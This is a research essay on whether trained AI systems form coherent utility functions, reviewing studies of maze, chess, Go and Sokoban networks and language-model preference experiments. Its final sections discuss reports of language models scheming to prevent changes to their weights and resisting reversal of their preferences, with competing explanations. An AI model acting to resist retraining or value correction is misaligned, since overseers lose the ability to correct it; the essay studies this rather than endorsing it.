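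In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the change in the network's activations when cheese appears in a maze, and a "corner vector", the change when a path opens to the extreme top right. They then added each vector to the activations or subtracted it.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in how often the mouse pursues cheese | Much less pursuit of cheese |
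| Corner | More pursuit of the corner | No less pursuit of the corner |

If the network worked by adding up a cheese term and a corner term, each vector should have had an effect both when added and when subtracted, but neither worked both ways. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector taken from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The edit therefore seems to change what the network registers about the maze, not how much weight it gives to cheese. Even with every activation available, beliefs and goals remained hard to separate.

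### One utility function for the mouse

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals that depend on context. But a single utility function can also send a mouse to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 8, and each step on the way multiplies the value by 0.95. The mouse maximises by going to the cheese, m steps away, rather than the corner, n steps away, whenever

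10 × 0.95^m > 8 × 0.95^n.

When the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 4.8 to the mouse. Cheese 12 steps away is worth 5.4, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 20 steps away, it is worth only 3.6, and the mouse goes to the corner. An observer could predict these choices from the distances, as Mini and colleagues did, even though the underlying values of the cheese and the corner never change.

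This function can't produce the straight-line effect, because it gives the same choice for any two mazes with the same m and n, however near the cheese looks. We could account for the effect by letting the value of cheese depend on how near it looks from where the mouse is standing, but that gives up strong coherence in any informative sense, just as letting the value of dog care depend on the woman's surroundings did. Or we could keep the function and assume that the mouse misjudges distances, mistaking cheese behind a wall for cheese a few steps away. This is quite plausible for a small network.

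If the mouse misjudges distances, a network better at finding routes should show less of the straight-line effect, but if nearness itself activates the pursuit of cheese, better route-finding needn't weaken the effect. The existing results don't decide between these two repairs, though comparing networks of different skill would help. A defender of P2 can fairly say that this mouse is nowhere near the capability limit, but reaching the limit would only correct its mistakes about routes. It wouldn't determine whether the corner should be worth 8, or anything at all, because that value comes from where the cheese was during training.

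### A chess program that wanders in won positions

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program whose design is close to the textbook picture of a maximiser. The researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those 15 billion estimates. To play, the program chooses the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Unlike most strong chess programs, it doesn't explicitly calculate possible continuations first.

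In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs may exploit its mistakes more effectively, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles, although its training data had included the starting position of only 1.33 per cent of them, so it isn't a lookup table like Block's imaginary machine.

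Even so, the network sometimes fails to win games that are practically over. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it would take three moves or five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may begin one winning plan, switch to another, and keep switching until it draws or blunders. Each move before that keeps the position won, so the network rates it as highly as any alternative. The dean's candidate lost her $60 in much the same way. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting Stockfish choose when the network's top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

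The network might have done better if a forced mate in n moves had counted as 0.99^n. A mate in three would then be worth 0.970 and a mate in five 0.951. The network sorts its predictions into 128 equal bands, each less than 0.8 percentage points wide, so it could in principle learn to tell the two apart and prefer the quicker win. The trouble therefore comes from maximising a quantity that doesn't measure progress, with no memory of a plan, rather than from maximising as such. Coherent behaviour doesn't require a stored utility, and a system that assigns a value to every option and picks the highest may still not behave coherently over a whole game.

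### Look-ahead that later layers overrule

A network that doesn't explicitly search might still look ahead to future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network in Leela Chess Zero does this. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network alone, which takes in a position and proposes a move after one pass through 15 layers.

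In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Leela's activations are organised by square, so the researchers could look for signs of the rook move on h4 before either side had moved. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't, and they found three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the activations on the square of the later move with ones from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer this typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by as much as a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the remaining squares gave only the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.
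- One part of the network passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple model that read the activations could name the square of the later move 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of model managed 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

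This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. However, Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions that seem to require looking ahead, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks ahead, as far as the player's fourth move. The part of the network that mattered most when the opponent captures a piece on the square it has just reached mattered much less in other kinds of puzzle, and some parts behaved differently when checkmate was near. Predicting consequences is the ability that critics most often say is missing from shard theory's account. In Leela, this ability seems to depend partly on mechanisms specific to certain situations, which is consistent with both shard theory and Yudkowsky's description of the cat.

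A network that looks ahead also may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela got wrong but would have solved had it stopped at an earlier layer. Signs of look-ahead remained, but the last layers had shifted towards safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quieter move. When they altered the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

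Leela has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the overruled puzzles, it gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move Leela chose. The two outputs rank the moves differently, so no single utility function over positions fits both. This is weaker evidence against coherence than it sounds, because obtaining those estimates means showing the network the position after each move, which amounts to a step of search that the network doesn't do by itself.

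Training would not have favoured caution in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1 per cent of the weight on the correct move. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so a habit that works in ordinary games carried over to them. The layers that contain the habit, at least, do improve ordinary play. Without its last layer, Leela's rating falls by about 600 points, so it would score about 3 points in 100 games against the full version. Someone who watched only ordinary games would see strong, purposeful play and have little reason to suspect that the network had found better moves and dropped them.

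Restoring the search corrects most of this. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network alone solved 88.6 per cent of the puzzles, and adding a search of 400 simulated continuations raised that to 99.6 per cent. This is the best support for P2 in the chess experiments. With enough search, the engine's moves reflect one standard, winning, and the network's habits matter less. But Sandmann and colleagues found that, because of the last layer, the search needs more computation to recover the overruled moves. Some of the network's habits will therefore still affect the moves of an engine with limited time.

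### Walking in circles with a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several teams have studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of how boxes move. It loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

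Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, read the network's plan from its activations and predicted where boxes would go up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the plan changed the next action as intended in about half of cases. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they counted every case where they could induce at least one of the three alternative directions without obviously ruining the level. If they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which is a modest case of wanting in the behaviourist sense. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found plans that drive the network's actions. These plans appeared during training at about the time the network began to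 benefit from extra thinking time.

The 2024 study also found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before its first important push, and it seems to use the extra steps to plan. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these loops than at other times. The network loses 0.1 points per step and ends up where it started, which looks like a money pump with nobody exploiting it. However, a four-step loop loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than 4 percentage points. In another version, the researchers made the penalty for standing still slightly smaller than the penalty for walking. The network spent more of its loops standing still, but their total length did not change.

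Here the boxes and the player are back where they were, but the plan inside the network has improved by an amount researchers can measure. This illustrates Ngo's point that nobody returns to exactly the same state, which can look like a technicality when the only difference is a traveller's memory of his trip. An observer who saw only the moves and counted only the board as the state would wrongly call the network incoherent.

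*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. Fifty-nine of its channels stand for directions, and a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. When the researchers erased the memory held in these channels, the network's success rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

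The earlier study found no sign that the network compares plans, though it reported low confidence in this conclusion. The later study found two routes active at the same time and identified the connections that determine which one prevails. These connections provide an exact rule for combining influences, the kind of rule that shard theory lacks and the account of the lamprey supplies. But the rule selects between routes to one goal, so it doesn't explain how a network would choose between dogs and diamonds.

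The same work shows how a utility function can predict behaviour well for the wrong reason. The network tends to take shorter routes, as a utility function that penalises extra steps would predict. But the values in its path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is complete sooner. Suppose a route grows by one square from each end at every tick of the network's internal clock. A route of 6 squares is complete after 3 ticks and one of 10 squares after 5. If the longer route started growing 3 ticks earlier, it would be complete first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. A network that compared the routes' lengths would be expected to take the shorter one anyway.

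Counting steps and racing to complete a route therefore lead to nearly the same choices on ordinary levels but to different ones on a suitable test. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, and that its goal differs harmlessly from the reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. Whether a race between paths amounts to having a goal is open to dispute, but understanding the mechanism was useful either way. When the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 levels, solved a 40-by-40 one.

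### Superhuman Go programs that lose to poor play

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat it, which won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same programs beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win consistently by the same method without a computer's help.

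A superhuman program can still lose like this if its flaw rarely comes up in normal play. Suppose it misjudges one kind of position nine times out of ten, and that position arises in one normal game in 100,000. It would then lose about one game in 110,000 because of the flaw, too few to notice in its rating. But an opponent who can force the position in every game will win nine games out of ten. A rating reflects average performance over the positions that ordinary opponents usually reach, while an adversary can aim for the worst position it can force.

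Training has the same blind spot, because it corrects mistakes only in positions that occur and leaves the network to generalise to the rest. A network with a correct general method for judging positions would apply it in strange positions too. One that relies partly on patterns from normal games can look equally good until someone moves the game outside those patterns, just as Leela's safe habits look good until a puzzle calls for a sacrifice. The attack also worked on other programs, which suggests that they share the weakness, perhaps because they learned in similar ways.

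A defender of the coherence picture can say that KataGo was wrong about the board but had nothing wrong with its preferences, since it would still rank a win above a loss in any position. This is right under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which don't require accurate beliefs. But the forecasts people draw from coherence are about efficient behaviour, which also requires accurate beliefs. If coherence is judged by how many opportunities an agent gives others to exploit it, as in *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, KataGo was much less coherent than its results against people suggested.

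The defender can also argue that an agent at the limit of capability would have no such weakness. This is consistent with everything Wang and colleagues found, but it implies that beating every human at a task is poor evidence of being near that limit. Someone who expects a superhuman system to behave like an ideal maximiser would need to know how it performs against opponents trying to find its worst case, or what its internals do in unfamiliar positions.

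A better reply is that KataGo can't learn during a game. A more general agent that kept losing to the same trick would notice and look for a remedy, so its weaknesses should shrink as people or other machines found them. An agent that understood why it was losing would also have an advantage over KataGo, which only receives corrections through training. But Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that were trained specifically to resist the attack and had encountered it many times, though more training or a different design might still remove it.

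## What language models show about coherence and internal structure

A game-playing network chooses only moves, so its choices reveal little about how it would weigh different kinds of goods. Language models trained as assistants will answer questions comparing almost any two outcomes. Researchers can test whether those answers fit one utility function, and in some models they can also examine the activations that produce them.

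### One ranking of 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to favour one letter.

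They then gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. This version of utility allows for some inconsistent answers, so a good fit shows that the answers follow one ranking apart from noise. It doesn't show that they meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly.

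In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted comparisons more accurately and cycles were rarer. If a model settled each comparison by a coin toss and then stuck to the result, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

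These results support the expectation that more capable systems make more consistent choices, at least when they answer short questions. They are less informative about completeness, the weakest premise of the coherence arguments. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter in both orders of the options, so averaging over the two orders gave each option 50 per cent. They interpret this as indifference because the averaging made the utilities fit better. But Thornley's collector, torn between the egg and the album, could produce the same 50 per cent. A researcher could distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference by improving one option slightly and asking again, provided the improvement was large enough to affect the model's choices elsewhere.

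Another of their findings fits poorly with strong coherence. They offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a choice between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum A due in t months is worth A/(1 + kt) today. Suppose k is 0.2. Then $1,500 in five months is worth $750 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are 20 months further away, the $1,500 is worth $250 and the $1,000 is worth $200, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. But if it applies the same curve again 20 months later, its preference will reverse and it will take the $1,000.

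An agent like that resembles the one at the jeweller's that pays to lock its diamond in a safe. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, so a model may have a single ranking at any given moment and still have preferences that conflict over time. But every choice in this test began from the present, so the results don't show whether any model would reverse its preferences.

### What the probes can and can't show

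Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it read a description of the outcome. The probes did better in larger models and in deeper layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

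An accurate linear probe is evidence that a network's activations contain information about utility, but the probe can compute the sum itself. Suppose one activation records how many months of dog care an outcome includes and another records how many diamonds. A probe that multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 40, then adds the results, will recover the accountant's utility function perfectly, even if the network never combines the two numbers. So an accurate linear probe is compatible with both a single stored utility and many separate influences.

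The probes also read each outcome without any surrounding situation. If a shard for dogs became active only at the kennels, a probe used only on descriptions that left out the kennels could not detect it. A better test would train a probe on outcomes described in one setting and use it in another. If it worked equally well in both, that would suggest a common valuation, but if it worked only where it was trained, the representation of value probably depends on context. Researchers would then have to alter the activations, as they did with the maze-solving mouse, to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

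Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations of language models playing simple games, in which the models divided money with others or searched for jobs. Most of the models favoured equal splits, apparently more strongly than people usually do in experiments. But these preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the prompts to hide the social setting, or added patterns called control vectors to the models' activations. This shows that something inside the models which affects their choices can be changed without retraining. It doesn't show whether the models keep separate valuations for separate contexts, since a single valuation used in every context could be equally easy to shift.

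### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran some of the experiments suspected that the model was not treating the options as a trade between lives. The prompts described each option as an observation about the world, such as 600 Christians being saved from a terminal illness, but didn't state that the people in the other option would then die. When the reader added this, the exchange rates fell sharply.

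| Exchange rate implied by GPT-4o's answers | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order within each pair stayed the same, but the sizes of the preferences changed. According to the reader, this is because the original prompts test how welcome a piece of news is. For example, if someone hears that an American has recovered from malaria, the surprising part is that an American caught it, which may mean there is an outbreak. A person could welcome this news less than news of a recovery in Nigeria without valuing American lives less.

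The study's first author replied that the prompts were meant to ask about news, and that stating who dies changes the outcomes. The reply is fair here because the two wordings differ in meaning. But any inconsistency could be explained away by treating the outcomes as different, as happened when Shah's construction counted every history as a separate outcome. The author also agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function, and said that the exchange rates came much closer to one to one when the models could reason before answering.

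This seems to conflict with the study's own checks. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But exchange rates can change a lot even when the utilities correlate strongly. Suppose the utility of saving N people from a country is ln N + b, where b depends on the country. If b differs by 1.8 between two countries, the exchange rate is e^1.8, or about 6 to 1. If the difference falls to 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 to 1. The utilities in the study ran from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 1.3 for one group among hundreds of outcomes would hardly affect the correlation.

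Other tests found less stability even in simple answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models' answers to a survey about values varied greatly with the order of the response scale and the response format, neither of which alters the meaning. The models also assessed cover letters, and their preferences depended on details such as whether they compared letters or rated them one at a time. Ratings on a scale may be less stable than choices between two options.

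*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), by Ford, Bahk and colleagues, also examines the size of preferences. They asked models how much a given person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $300 for a kayak and $200 for a bicycle, then $100 should make up for swapping the kayak for the bicycle. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The results show that a model can rank a kayak above a bicycle every time and still give inconsistent answers about how much more the person values it. They don't show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent, because the judgements are about someone else's preferences.

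A minor part of *Utility Engineering* provides the best evidence that coherent choices and context-dependent internals can coexist. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and then fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The same network therefore produced very different rankings depending on the name in the prompt.

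This is close to what shard theory would predict, since the context determines which preferences affect the choice. It doesn't establish that the network contains shards, because a single general ability to predict what a person would say could produce all the rankings. But it does show that a utility function fitted to a model's answers in one context may not describe the whole model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly argues that, in ordinary use, the context in which people deploy a model reshapes its preferences and values.

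### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays exactly the same. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, partly on the strength of the survey that placed an ant above a human for coherence. (Only 11 people did the ranking.) To test the idea on language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

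error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In programming tasks, the researchers scored each test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model fails a test in a fraction f of its attempts, the error is f, the squared bias is f² and the variance is f(1 − f), so error-incoherence is 1 − f. It is 0 for a model that always fails and 0.9 for one that fails once in ten attempts, so a high figure doesn't mean the model performs badly.

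Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software fixes and questions about AI safety. Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks tend to be harder, but difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half had more inconsistent errors than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

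Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

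Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 0.23. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't take an action ten times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish this conclusion, even under Hägele and colleagues' definition of coherence. The models date from 2025, and almost all the tasks had a right answer that the developers also wanted the models to give. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that if developers train a model on a badly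 chosen objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model improves.

Error-incoherence also differs from the incoherence in money-pump arguments. It compares a system's results with a target the researchers chose, whereas a money pump uses the agent's own preferences. The dean's candidate could accept the same three trades and lose $60 every time. If losing money counts as the error, her error-incoherence is 0, even though her preferences are cyclic. The absent-minded driver is more incoherent by this measure when he follows his best policy and tosses coins, which scores 0.25, than when he always takes the first exit and never gets home, which scores 0.

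A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* describes another sense of coherence, in which a system is well organised and makes efficient trade-offs between its parts. The commenter thinks Google is less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Efficient trade-offs between parts are closer to what Udell and Ngo have in mind, but measuring how much answers vary doesn't measure them either.

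Error-incoherence doesn't detect shards either. The woman with the dogs and the diamonds might always buy dog care at the kennels and diamonds at the jeweller's, so repeated trials in either place would show no variation. To detect shards, researchers would have to separate variation within a context from variation between contexts. Suppose a model chooses the dog 90 per cent of the time in one context and 10 per cent in another. If both contexts are equally common, the total variance is 0.25, with 0.09 from variation within contexts and 0.16 from variation between them. In an experiment like this, only the variation between contexts would be evidence of influences that depend on context.

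### Turner's prediction about long tasks

In late 2023, Turner responded to Soares's claim that systems good at long projects will also want things. He predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, without general goal-directedness that carried over between situations. He expected most of their agency to come from the surrounding software, which would prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review the result.

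He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that readers, or automatic judges that mostly agreed with readers, preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these imply about a 60 per cent chance of both.

The part about long tasks has held up well, judging by results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at least 270 times as long. METR considers figures above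 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are mostly about software, so the results don't settle the bet about novels, and a 16-hour task is still much shorter than the projects Soares had in mind.

METR's figures don't show whether a model's goals carry over between tasks. The best evidence on that is mixed:

- Stated preferences carry over to some extent, since the rankings in *Utility Engineering* survived translation and long software logs.
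- They are a weaker guide to other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. A museum fire in a questionnaire is also plainly hypothetical.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* goes further, reporting a gap between the fitted utilities and what models do, although those utilities predicted their choices between outcomes very well.
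- The inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues found on longer tasks are some evidence against a steady hidden goal. But a goal that conflicted with none of the tasks would have caused no errors for them to measure.

On balance, the evidence favours Turner, because researchers have found consistent answers more easily than goals that direct behaviour across unrelated tasks. It isn't strong, since most of it comes from questionnaires and short tasks, while the prediction is about long ones.

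Turner's critics also doubted that anyone could say what would refute him. One replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about the meaning of "tool-like", and that defining it would take several scientific advances. Turner answered that a bet needs only human judges, perhaps AI researchers responding to a poll. Another participant proposed that a system is tool-like if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour would almost never amount to powerful optimisation that people couldn't correct. By this definition, a calculator is tool-like, but a larger system that contains one may not be. The answer could therefore differ between a model and the agent that a company builds around it.

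A more direct test would be to give a system several long, unrelated tasks, each with a chance to advance some other aim by doing the task slightly less well. The results would count against Turner if the system advanced the same aim in most of the tasks without being told to, and kept doing so when the researchers changed the wording and the surrounding software. They would support him if the system's targets changed with its instructions and it stopped when asked.

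### Imitation of stories about AI

Even if a system pursued one aim across unrelated tasks, it might have learned to do so from its training text, which includes many descriptions of AI systems that maximise a single goal and resist changes to it. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* discusses why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, much as AIs do in such stories. One explanation is that almost any sufficiently intelligent mind would do this. Another is that the models are imitating the stories, in which case different predictions about AI might have led to different behaviour.

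Byrnes offers a third explanation, that when developers train models to be helpful and honest, they also implicitly train them to prefer staying that way. A model with that preference has a reason to resist changes to its values, whatever it has read about AI.

The findings of Mazeika and colleagues fit all three. In their tests, larger models were less likely to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Greater coherence could explain this, but larger models also have more information about how people expect an AI to answer such a question. The example of the politicians is a reason for caution, because a model that can produce Sanders's ranking from what it has read could also produce the ranking of an imagined AI. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their training text. If they are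 right, the text influences what the models prefer, though it may not explain why their preferences are consistent.

Imitated behaviour can still be harmful, since a system that copies a scheming AI closely enough will scheme. But whether coherence comes from imitation or from capability affects how we should expect a model to behave in new situations. If capability produces coherence, a more capable model should be more coherent even where its training text offers no example to follow. If the model is imitating a character, its behaviour should depend on cues about which character to play, and could change when those cues disappear. Both explanations might eventually apply to the same system, because a mind that takes expected utility maximisation as its ideal could get better at it with practice.

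Researchers could separate imitation from other causes of coherence by training similar models on text with and without descriptions of goal-seeking AI, and comparing how coherence and resistance to change grow with size. The Sokoban network is a small control case because it learned from rewards without reading anything, so its habit of planning and returning to a good plan can't be imitation. But its only goal was to solve the current puzzle, and it had no chance to protect that goal from change.
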